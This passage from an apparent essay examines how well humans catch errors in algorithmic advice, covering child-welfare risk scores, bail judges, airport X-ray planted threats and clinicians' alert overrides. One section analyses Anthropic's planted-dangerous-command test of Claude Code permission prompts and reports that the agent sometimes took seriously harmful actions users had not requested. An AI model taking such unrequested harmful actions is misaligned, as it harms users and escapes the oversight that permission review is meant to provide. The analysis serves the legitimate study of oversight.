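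The outcome data also have a gap. Nobody visits a family whose call the worker declined, so researchers can check decisions to investigate far better than decisions not to. *Better Together?* (2025) avoids some of these difficulties by reporting a randomised trial covering 4,681 families, in which chance determined whether the teams allocating investigations could consult a risk score. Teams were free to ignore the score but looked at it in at least 73% of decisions, and access to it improved outcomes for children. This is good evidence for combining workers with the tool, but it doesn't show how much the workers' disagreements with the tool contributed.

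### What caseworkers say when they see the score

Researchers can also study what people say while they decide. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. Some teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years.

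The teams read the family's history and the new report, discussed them, and reached an initial view before they opened the score and made a final decision. This is close to the order the European Union's briefing suggests, and it let the researchers hear whether the score changed anybody's mind.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but reconsidered some unexplained lacerations after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, they contacted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a joint investigation. Across all the reports, the researchers found no significant association between the score and the decision.

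A log of final decisions would have misrepresented these meetings. It would have recorded an acceptance whenever the score matched the team's view, even though the team had made up its mind before seeing the score and so was not deferring to it. Review times would also have been hard to interpret. Teams spent about 12 minutes on an average report but as little as one minute on some, and the shortest discussions were generally about clear-cut cases.

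But the transcripts do not show that the teams were good at catching the tool's errors. Caseworkers never questioned a score that agreed with them, so when they and the tool were both wrong, the score could only have made them more confident. They mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me".

When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they tended to find reasons to discount it. They argued that the tool gave too much weight to a family's past or to particular factors such as alcohol, or that it didn't account for context. Some of these objections were sound. The score didn't use the new report, so it could not reflect an injury described there. Other explanations were mistaken. One caseworker attributed a low score to the family having only one drink-driving charge on record, but the tool didn't use parents' criminal records.

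Nobody in the study established which scores were wrong, so *a*, *b* and *d*′ are all unknown. It also isn't clear what would count as a wrong score. A child with the highest possible score had a 35% chance of removal within two years, so most such children stayed at home. The fact that a child stayed at home therefore doesn't prove that the score was wrong, or that a team was right to overrule it. In Allegheny, the researchers could at least identify scores that the software had calculated from bad data.

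The meetings took place in one county, Douglas, soon after the tool's introduction, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them. Still, the score mattered strikingly less there than in Allegheny. Douglas County's teams saw the score last and could disregard it, while Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline the highest-risk cases. Those arrangements may explain much of the difference, although the two counties surely differ in other ways.

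### Planted commands in a coding agent

An organisation can measure *a* directly, without waiting for an accident, by running a *planted-error test*. It inserts outputs known to be wrong and counts how many of them reviewers stop.

Anthropic ran a large test of this kind on people supervising Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers, which writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, the agent asks permission before doing anything that might cause damage. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026). An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a piece of work.

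Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people examine plans but click through permission prompts. That may well be true, but under the formula, equally careful review of both would also produce these figures if users wanted to change around 40% of plans and 3% of commands. Most commands are routine, so *e* is small and even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. A plan can fall short in many more ways, some of which are not the agent's fault. For example, a user may see the plan written out and realise that she wants something else.

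The 97% approval rate also covers only the prompts that people see, so it leaves out commands that ran without one. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched the prompts off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are direct instructions to the computer's operating system.

The planted-error test avoids most of these problems. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for what they thought was a coding study. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it.

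Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers stopped about 17% of the planted commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. The automated check that Anthropic wanted to use in place of the users blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it allowed.

A catch rate of 13.6% is very low for commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous, and with more than a thousand testers, chance can account for only a couple of percentage points. This rate is much stronger evidence that these reviewers were not protecting anyone than the 97% approval rate is. However, the announcement does not give *b*, the testers' refusal rate for safe commands. Ordinary users refuse 3% of prompts, but that figure cannot substitute for *b* because they are different people doing different work. If the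 testers refused 3% of safe commands, they had some ability to tell safe commands from dangerous ones, but if they refused 13.6%, they had none.

Without *b*, the drop from 17% to 5% is also ambiguous, because the testers may have stopped reading or may have read just as well but become less willing to interrupt the work. With a constant *d*′ of 0.8, for example, *a* would fall from 17% to 5% if refusals of safe commands fell from 4% to 0.7%. An employer would want to know which had happened, because showing fewer prompts might help inattentive testers, while unwilling ones might need an easier way to object.

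Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when the command appeared. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly people who click quickly, part of the decline reflects who was tested rather than fatigue.

Another reason for caution is that Anthropic published the figures to justify making the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. It also designed the test, chose the commands and decided what to report. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and they would presumably have looked harder if their own files had been at stake. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the planted commands were obvious.

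Anthropic also offers some evidence from people working on their own projects. It took sessions that its safety systems had already flagged and had an AI model grade the harm in each. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved commands themselves, and in 2.4% of those under the automated check. But users chose which mode to work in, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

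The average also hides differences between individuals. Some of the 143 testers who refused may read every command, and their own catch rates could be close to 100%. Anthropic conceded something similar in its earlier post, calling the automated check "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that permission prompts protect typical users, but it can't show whether a particular programmer was paying attention.

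### False threats in airport X-rays

Airport security uses planted errors daily. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has software that projects pictures of guns and explosives onto the X-ray images of passengers' real bags, and the officer at the screen is supposed to spot them. According to *Covert Testing*, an archived TSA page, the software picks at random from tens of thousands of images, so one can appear in any carry-on bag at any time. *Threat Image Projection*, another archived TSA page, gives the purposes as keeping officers attentive, evaluating them individually and shaping their training.

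GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the auditors of the US Congress, explains how the agency uses the results. Managers at each airport must check every officer's score monthly. An officer who identifies less than a target percentage of the images must take remedial training. The target is secret, and GAO published no scores because they were sensitive and it did not consider the data reliable.

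One reason was that nearly 14% of airports sent no results to the national database in the 2013 fiscal year. Some had new X-ray machines that were incompatible with the software, so nobody was running the test there. Others had old machines that could not upload results automatically, and their staff had not uploaded them by hand. The agency had no procedure for detecting missing results. It also had not analysed the results for national trends, because it regarded the test mainly as a tool for local managers.

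The images also change. The agency may replace an image that officers nearly always spot with a harder one, and may review whether an image they nearly always miss is unrealistic. This makes sense for training, but it makes the score unreliable as a measure over time, because officers could improve every year while their average stayed flat.

An X-ray machine shows the officer a picture but does not recommend letting the bag through, so her position differs somewhat from the benefits clerk's. The test measures whether she notices a threat that nothing has pointed out to her. Missing it is more like the omission errors in Skitka's flight simulator than like failing to override bad advice. A benefits office could still adapt the method fairly easily by adding made-up claims with wrong recommendations to the clerks' queues. Medical researchers do something similar when they show clinicians deliberately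 wrong AI advice.

### What planted errors miss

Planted errors can only test whether reviewers catch mistakes that someone has already thought of. If the office planted refusals that contradict the tax record, clerks might become very good at catching those but still approve every refusal caused by a fault nobody has imagined, such as database queries that return zeros. A catch rate for obvious mistakes also probably overstates the same reviewers' rate for subtle ones, so a low rate like the one in Anthropic's test is more informative than a high rate would have been.

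A test that counts only catches also rewards refusing too much, since a clerk who refuses everything will stop every planted error. The office therefore needs to estimate *b* too, by auditing a sample of ordinary cases and counting how many correct recommendations the clerk refused. Say she stops 30 of 50 planted errors and refuses 4 of 200 recommendations that the audit finds correct. Then *a* is 60%, *b* is 2% and *d*′ is about 2.3, which together give her manager a much better idea of her work than any approval rate could.

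Fifty planted errors per clerk is a lot, but smaller tests measure individuals poorly. If a clerk catches 16 out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. An office that gives each clerk one planted error a month would need 20 months to get even that rough an estimate. Pooling the clerks' results gives a precise figure for the whole office sooner, but it hides a clerk who catches nothing.

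Frequent testing also changes the behaviour it measures. If the software is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the office plants an error in one of every 50, clerks will see about twenty times as many errors as the software makes. That may keep them alert, which is one of the TSA's stated aims. But the catch rate is then measured on clerks who expect to be tested, and it might fall once the testing ends.

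For some decisions, planting errors is impossible or wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to experiment by giving hotline workers false risk scores about real children, which is why the accident in Allegheny was valuable. Tests on invented cases avoid the harm, but people may decide differently when they know that no real child is involved. Researchers also cannot plant errors in decisions that have no agreed right answer, as with many prison sentences.

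Most of these tests stop when the reviewer objects and do not check whether the objection has any effect. The TSA partly covers this with separate covert tests, in which people try to carry prohibited items through a working checkpoint. These test the bag search and other procedures as well as whether the officer notices the item. GAO put the number at roughly 6,500 a year under one programme, with classified results. A benefits office could do the same by planting a wrong refusal and, after the clerk objects, following the case through her supervisor and the payment system to see whether the fictitious claimant is paid.

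## Judges who often depart from risk scores

Judges in American criminal courts reject a computer's advice far more often than Anthropic's testers rejected dangerous commands. When New York City's risk assessment recommended releasing people charged with violent felonies on only a promise to return, judges followed that recommendation just 30% of the time. If frequent overrides showed that humans decide, these courts would be a strong example.

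Whether the judges decide well is a separate question, and bail is one of the few areas where researchers can try to answer it. They can check whether a released defendant came back to court and whether the police arrested him again. But they can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the evidence is missing for the people whom judges detained against the advice.

### How a score becomes advice

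After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial and on what terms. She may release him on his promise to return (release on recognizance), add conditions such as regular check-ins, require him to pay bail to get out, or detain him. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely he is to miss a court date or be arrested again if she releases him.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a risk-scoring tool used in a large mid-Atlantic city. The tool assigns points for factors such as the defendant's age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges. One total, from 0 to 73, predicts missed court dates, and another, from 0 to 30, predicts new arrests. The tool converts each total into a score from 1 to 6, which the judge sees.

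A fixed table converts each pair of scores into a recommendation. The recommendation is release without conditions for the lowest pairs (about 25% of cases), release with check-ins by phone or in person for middling pairs (about 59%), and detention for any pair with a new-arrest score of 6 (the remaining 16%).

The two scores are predictions, but somebody had to choose the table that turns them into recommendations, because no statistic can establish that a 6 deserves jail and a 5 does not. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, stresses that the same predictions are compatible with many different recommendations. Kentucky's judges, for example, already had each defendant's risk level before June 2011, when a new policy started recommending that they set no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk.

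A judge may override the advice because she thinks the score is wrong about this defendant, or because she accepts the score but disagrees with the policy's cutoff, and the record looks the same in both cases.

### How often judges depart from it

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases in the mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. The overall override rate was only 18% because the tool recommended release much more often than detention. In roughly 10 of every 100 cases, judges detained a defendant the tool recommended releasing, and in about 9 they released one it recommended detaining.

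These judges spent little time on each case. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video link and usually lasted less than five minutes. They typically asked the defendant no questions, and the prosecutor almost never attended.

New York City's pretrial release assessment predicts only whether people will return to court. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, a report for the Data Collaborative for Justice, examined 251,917 decisions from 2021 to 2023. The assessment recommended release on recognizance for 88% of people. Judges mostly agreed with its recommendations in misdemeanour cases, but not in violent felony cases.

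Stevenson and Doleac (2018) looked at two states that had adopted risk tools to lock up fewer people. Kentucky's 2011 law made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Virginia adopted a sentencing tool statewide in its 2003 fiscal year to identify the lowest-risk 25% of nonviolent offenders for diversion from prison or jail. In both states, judges kept the final decision.

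| Setting and period | Advice | Share of cases in which judges departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city, 2016–2020 | Release | 12% |
| Mid-Atlantic city, 2016–2020 | Detain | 54% |
| New York City, 2021–2023 | Release on recognizance, violent felony | 70% |
| New York City, 2021–2023 | Release on recognizance, nonviolent felony | 49% |
| New York City, 2021–2023 | Release on recognizance, misdemeanour | 17% |
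| Kentucky, after the 2011 reform | No money bail | About two-thirds (median judge) |
| Virginia, after statewide adoption | Divert from prison or jail | About 60% (median judge) |

These rates are not strictly comparable because the researchers counted different things as overrides. In the mid-Atlantic city, a defendant counted as released if he paid his bail and as detained if he didn't, so whether the judge had overridden the tool could depend on whether the defendant could afford bail. In Kentucky, Stevenson and Doleac counted any money bail as a departure from the default, even if the defendant paid it and was released. About 31% of all defendants in the mid-Atlantic city were released after a judge set monetary conditions, which the algorithm there never recommends. Many of those cases would count as overrides under the definition used in Kentucky.

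Averages also hide large differences between judges. In a 2024 study for the research institute RAND, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The researchers could not explain about half of this variation by anything they knew about the judges, such as their age, area or previous job.

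Some of the variation comes from general leniency. For nonviolent felonies, judges in the Bronx followed 72% of New York's recommendations to release on recognizance, compared with around 40% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Bronx judges were also the most likely to release people on recognizance when the assessment advised against it. They released more people whatever the advice was, so their higher rate of agreement with release recommendations doesn't show that they trusted the assessment more.

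A decision can also match a tool's advice by coincidence. Albright cites ethnographic work by Pruss (2023), who found that Pennsylvania judges largely ignored a tool meant to help them with sentencing. A log would still record any sentence that matched the tool's advice as an acceptance, as it would have for the Douglas County teams.

### Why they depart

Stevenson and Doleac attribute much of the judges' resistance in Kentucky and Virginia to incentives. Kentucky's voters elect these judges, and Virginia's legislature appoints and reappoints them. The usual assumption is that a judge will lose votes if someone she released commits a crime, but that few voters will notice if she jails someone harmless. A judge worried about keeping her job therefore has a reason to reject advice to release, even if she thinks the prediction is accurate. Stevenson and Doleac contrast this with New Jersey,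 where jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk tool. Governors appoint the judges there, and the governors at the time supported the reform.

Judges may also worry about their broader standing. According to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a score that misrepresents someone's risk can damage both its own legitimacy and that of the official who uses it.

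A different explanation is that judges count some facts twice. Goh and colleagues found that New York's judges were less likely to follow a recommendation to release if the person had earlier convictions or no current address, although the assessment had already taken criminal history and housing into account. In violent-felony cases with that recommendation, judges released 26% of Black people and 43% of white people on recognizance. The 17-point gap shrank to 9 points after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including criminal history, which suggests that double counting explains part of the gap.

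Goh and colleagues clearly think that judges should follow the assessment more often. They point out that 90% of the people who were recommended for release on recognizance, and whom judges released before trial, attended every court date. But this figure leaves out everyone who stayed in jail. If judges were good at spotting people who would abscond and kept them in jail, the figure would make the assessment look more accurate than it was. For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether any override that keeps someone in jail was right.

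### Comparing a judge with the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues developed a way around the missing outcomes. They begin with two figures for each judge, the share of defendants she releases and the share of those released who go on to miss court or get arrested again, which they call misconduct. They want to know what the misconduct rate would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores and working upwards. The effect of the judge's discretion is then

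judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

A positive result means that the judge did worse than the algorithm. A judge who ranks defendants by risk as the algorithm does, but is stricter than the policy, will override many recommendations to release. Her result will still be zero, because she releases the same people that a stricter version of the algorithm would have released. Holding the release rate fixed separates her skill from her leniency, much as *d*′ separates a clerk's ability to spot errors from her willingness to object.

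The second term is hard to estimate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and the algorithm would also release 80, but the judge released only 70 of those and detained the other 10. The researchers know what the 70 did, but they cannot know what the 10 would have done. Leaving the 10 out could make the algorithm look better than it is if the judge had noticed something worrying about them.

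Without an assumption about how the detained defendants would have behaved if released, it is impossible to tell how many judges did worse than the algorithm. The share could be anywhere from 0%, if all of those defendants would have offended, to 98%, if none would have.

Researchers can get around this problem because the court's rota assigns judges to cases more or less by chance. Within a given shift and period, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, so the defendants one judge releases can provide evidence about those another judge detains. The calculation has four steps.

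1. Choose a cut-off on the risk score and take every defendant at or below it. Some judges release 85% of this group, say, and others nearly all of it.
2. Find the misconduct rate for the whole group. If a judge released nearly everyone in it, hardly any outcomes are missing, and her figure is close to the answer. Otherwise, plot each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, draw the line that fits best, and extend it to a release rate of 100%.
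3. Repeat this for other cut-offs and join up the results. This gives the algorithm's misconduct rate for any share of defendants it might release.
4. Compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, and then estimate what share of judges did worse, allowing for the fact that a judge with few cases may look good or bad by luck.

At its actual cut-off, for instance, the algorithm recommends releasing 84.5% of defendants, and the misconduct rate on the line is 13.8%. If a judge also releases 84.5%, and 17% of those released miss court or get arrested again, her discretion has added 3.2 percentage points to the misconduct rate.

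Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the 62 judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. They also estimate that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

The 90% estimate is much more precise than the 69% estimate. Its standard error is about 6 points, so a true figure below three-quarters would be surprising. The 69% has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 97%. Many judges may have done no better than a coin flip, but the data are only weak evidence that this was true of most of them.

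Even more strangely, the judges would have had a lower misconduct rate if they had released everybody. The rate was 15.9% among the people they did release, and the line gives an estimate of 14.7% for all defendants. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people they jailed would have missed court or been arrested again. The judges would then have been jailing safer people than they released. I would not put much weight on this result, because the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, and moving it two points up or down changes the implied figure for the jailed group to about 20% or to less than zero. The comparison with the algorithm does not depend on this result alone, though.

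### What the comparison assumes

The method is valid only if judges see similar defendants, and the records suggest they did, once Angelova and colleagues allowed for shift and period. It also assumes that the line stays accurate up to 100%. They drew the line in other ways and got similar results. In the most cautious version, they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off and assumed the best or the worst about everyone beyond that point. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

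The comparison's most important assumption is that judges aim only for a low misconduct rate, so a judge who is pursuing something else will look unskilled. The law in this city supports the assumption, because it lets bail judges consider a fact about the defendant only if it bears on the risk of misconduct. Sentencing judges may pursue several aims at once, and Angelova and colleagues accept that their method would be hard to apply to sentencing. The method could not settle whether the judges in Virginia and Pennsylvania were wrong to disregard their tools.

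Judges do not always keep to the permitted aim. They might care more about violence than about missed court dates, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. With each kind of misconduct weighted by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges might also accept more misconduct in return for treating racial groups more equally. About a third did produce smaller racial disparities than the algorithm among defendants who posed the same risk, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so this trade-off does not explain the other judges' poor results.

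The researchers also repeated the comparison within groups defined by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge. At least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. This makes it unlikely that most judges were simply favouring one of these groups. It does not rule out other motives, because a judge could try to keep parents with their children, or workers in their jobs, within every group. Angelova and colleagues concede that such a judge would be failing at her legal task but might not be misjudging anyone's risk. Some people would call her decisions humane, and the misconduct rate cannot show whether they are right.

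### What the better judges did differently

An estimated 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, apparently not by luck. Judges' performance in the earlier half of their cases predicted their performance in the later half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

To see what set the good judges apart, Angelova and colleagues sorted all 62 into a low-skill group, each at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm, and a high-skill group of everyone else. Because the cutoff is so high, some judges in the high-skill group probably did worse than the algorithm too.

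The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often. They did so at similar points on the risk scale and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. A court manager who ranked these judges by override rate would have learned nothing about which of them were good at the job. (In hiring, by contrast, Angelova and colleagues cite work by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires.)

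The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm left out. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone, then estimated how much misconduct those predicted decisions would have led to. The estimates were nearly the same for both groups. The high-skill judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, so whatever else they considered helped. The low-skill judges' actual decisions were worse, so they would have done better by deciding as the model predicted.

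Low-skill judges seem to have given the wrong weight to some of the information in the reports they read before each hearing. Compared with their colleagues, they were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more lenient when the charge involved violence against an adult or a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, both of which predicted misconduct.

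Low-skill judges also overreacted to recent cases. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a very serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, their release rate for other, unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rate hardly changed. An analyst looking only at the log would see a burst of overrides after such a case and might mistake it for extra vigilance.

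High-skill judges set money bail about 10 percentage points less often and more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. This complicates the claim that they were better at predicting misconduct. If supervision and treatment reduce misconduct, some of these judges' success came from helping defendants after release rather than from choosing the right ones to release. Either ability would be a good reason to keep a human involved, but only choosing better whom to release is a skill at correcting the algorithm.

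Few of the judges' personal characteristics predicted whether they were in the high-skill group. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no clear difference, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the paper, by Angelova and colleagues, in 2025, and the abstract there reports both the 90% and the 10% figures. The 90% figure alone supports automating bail decisions, but the 10% figure is a reason to find out which judges should have discretion.

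### Influence that leaves no override

A tool may change many of a judge's decisions even if she rejects most of its advice. The best evidence comes from Kentucky, because the state introduced recommendations for only some defendants. From June 2011, judges received advice against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk defendants. The method of calculating risk stayed the same.

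Albright found that decisions to set no money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk defendants. For defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk, the rise was around 40%.

Some of that effect might have come from the predictions rather than the recommendation, since the 2011 policy also required judges to consider risk levels that some had been ignoring. Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation doesn't, and estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she concluded that the recommendation by itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the line.

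She also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge could see that they were low-risk without help, so being told their risk level should have made little difference. The share of lenient decisions in these cases still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that advice changes how much blame a judge takes for a mistake. A judge who releases someone on her own initiative takes all the blame if he commits a crime, but if she was following an official recommendation, whoever designed it shares the blame. This fits Stevenson and Doleac's account of judges who fear the voters, and it means that a recommendation can change a judge's decision without changing her opinion of the defendant.

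Kentucky's judges therefore overrode the advice very often, yet it still had a large effect on their decisions. Suppose that a judge would spare 26 of 100 defendants from money bail without any recommendation, but spares 35 when the recommendation is to spare them all, an increase of about 35%. She departs from the advice in 65 cases, which is close to the rate for Kentucky's median judge. But the advice changed her decision in 9 of the 35 cases where she agreed with it, assuming that it never made her less lenient. The log would record 35 acceptances without identifying those 9.

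The change in bail decisions had little effect on how many defendants were released. If judges had followed every recommendation, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen from 63% to 100%. Stevenson and Doleac found that it reached only 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. Many of the people whom the advice spared from money bail would presumably have paid it and been released anyway. The advice also influenced judges less over time. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges "were going back to their prior ways", and by the start of 2016 more than half of the initial rise in release without bail had disappeared.

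The results from the mid-Atlantic city were similarly mixed. Judges there rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain, but the release rate still dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the threshold where the advice switched from release to detain. Defendants just above and below the threshold had almost the same number of points, so differences in their behaviour can't explain such a sudden drop. The score shown to judges also changed there, from 5 to 6, so the drop reflects the combined effect of the score and the advice.

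A cleaner test is to randomize which cases come with a score. In a trial that did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, showing the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. The score may still have influenced individual cases, because making a judge stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others may barely change the average. Green and Chen (2019) ran online experiments in which members of the public predicted how risky defendants were. Participants who saw a risk score made better predictions than those who did not, but worse ones than the score alone. They were not judges and nobody's freedom was at stake, but Angelova and colleagues also found, in a real court, that people with access to good advice did worse than the advice alone.

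Trials like these can detect a score's influence because they include a comparison group of decisions made without it, which ordinary court records lack. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether New York's judges considered the assessment at all, or just happened to agree with it in misdemeanour cases and disagree in felony cases. A judge who discards the report unread will often depart from it, and so will a judge who studies every line and gives too much weight to a missing telephone number. Both are using their discretion, and a high override rate is good evidence of that, but it doesn't show that they used it carefully or reached the right decision.

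## Clinicians who dismiss alerts and follow diagnoses

Doctors reject some computer advice even more often than bail judges do, and accept other advice too readily. They usually go ahead with a prescription when software warns that two drugs may interact, but they often adopt the diagnosis that software suggests for a scan, even when researchers have deliberately made it wrong. Medicine is also easier to study than bail, because a pharmacist or another doctor can often judge later, from the patient's record, whether ignoring a warning was sensible.

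### How often doctors override medication alerts

*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) covers three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of warnings about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate prescriptions. The software also issued three other types of alert, which suggested changes based on the patient's age, the patient's kidney function or the hospital's list of preferred drugs. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, lists the same study with all six types and an override rate of 46.2%. If both figures are right, the hospital's override rate differs by 27 percentage points depending only on which alerts are counted.

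The review also includes an outpatient study in which clinicians overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts. The highest override rate in the review is 96.2%. For drug-interaction alerts alone, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reports a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

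*Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era* (Bryant, Fletcher and Payne, 2014) reports a rate near the top of that range. Over four days in a large teaching hospital system, 461 physicians entered 18,354 medication orders and saw 2,455 alerts. They overrode 95.1% of the drug-interaction alerts and 90.9% of the allergy alerts, although the hospitals had already worked hard to cut useless warnings.

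These physicians averaged only 1.3 alerts a day, and those who saw more did not override a significantly larger share. Bryant and colleagues concluded that alert fatigue did not seem to contribute to overrides, but their data can't support that conclusion. The correlation they report (*R*² = 0.03, *p* = 0.41) would be highly significant across 461 separate physicians, so the test probably compared only a couple of dozen data points, perhaps groups of physicians, and could have missed any link that was not strong. Four days of records also can't show a habit that physicians formed over years.

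### Whether the overrides were justified

To judge an override, reviewers need a rule for each type of alert. According to Poly and colleagues, physicians, pharmacists and nurses on the research teams drew up these rules from guidelines and earlier research, and revised them until they agreed. Reviewers then compared the doctor's stated reason with the patient's chart. If a doctor had dismissed a warning because the patient already tolerated the drug, for example, they looked for earlier prescriptions. When two reviewers rated the same cases, they mostly agreed, with kappa values from 0.79 to 0.97, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

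Reviewers at Nanji and colleagues' hospital judged about 60% of overrides appropriate. The share was 98% for duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% for allergy alerts, but 26.4% for age-based suggestions and 2.2% for kidney-based ones.

In the outpatient study, reviewers examined 600 overrides and judged 53% appropriate on average. Its clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often, at 77.4% and 78.0%. But the reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. Per 100 alerts of each type, that gives:

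| | Allergy alerts | Kidney alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriately overridden | 71 | 9 |
| Inappropriately overridden | 6 | 69 |
| Accepted | 23 | 22 |

A manager who compared override rates would see no difference between the two columns. Clinicians were mostly right to dismiss the allergy alerts, but they overrode at least 69 kidney alerts that deserved a response. Even if all 22 accepted kidney alerts also deserved a response, clinicians overrode 69 of the 91 they should have heeded, or about three-quarters. The same calculation for allergy alerts gives 6 of 29, or about a fifth. The samples were fairly small, so these figures are rough, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap between 12% and 92%.

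An override can be appropriate even when the alert was right. A doctor who wants to keep a patient on two interacting drugs can override the warning and order blood tests to watch for harm. The log records that she rejected the machine's advice, even if she ordered the tests only because of the alert.

In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) checked whether doctors actually order the tests. They studied primary care practices attached to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where a committee had already removed many false alarms. From the prescribers who had received at least 20 drug-interaction alerts, they took the 62 with the highest override rates and randomly picked eight overrides from each, 496 in all.

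A physician and a pharmacist first looked for drug combinations too dangerous to justify, such as sildenafil with nitroglycerin, which can make blood pressure fall sharply. They judged the remaining 338 overrides, or 68.2%, appropriate. A pharmacist then read the charts for those 338 to see whether the doctor had done what the override implied. A doctor who promised to monitor a patient on methotrexate had to have ordered the test within three days, or within three weeks for warfarin.

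Of the 496 overrides, 338 (68%) were appropriate. In 121 of these, doctors had promised to monitor the patient, but they did so in only 43 (35.5%). Across all 338, they followed through in 214, so if an override counts as sound only when the follow-up happened, the share of sound overrides drops from 68% to 43%. The reasons doctors pick from a menu are therefore weak evidence of what they thought. "Will monitor as recommended" was the most common choice, and it was also one of a few clicks that let them finish the prescription.

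These clinicians override alerts the most, so the result may not apply to their colleagues. The override rate also excludes alerts for interactions that the software classed as life-threatening. For those, doctors had to stop one of the drugs before they could go on, so their perfect compliance is not evidence about their judgement.

The share of overrides judged appropriate can depend as much on reviewers' standards as on doctors' behaviour. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports an override rate of 78.2% for kidney alerts, practically the same as in the outpatient study above, and covers the same three years in what seem to be the same clinics. Its reviewers judged 29.4% of 289 overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in the other study. They made allowances, for instance, for patients whose kidney function had dipped only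 temporarily. A high kappa shows that two reviewers applied the same criteria in the same way, but another team might have chosen different criteria.

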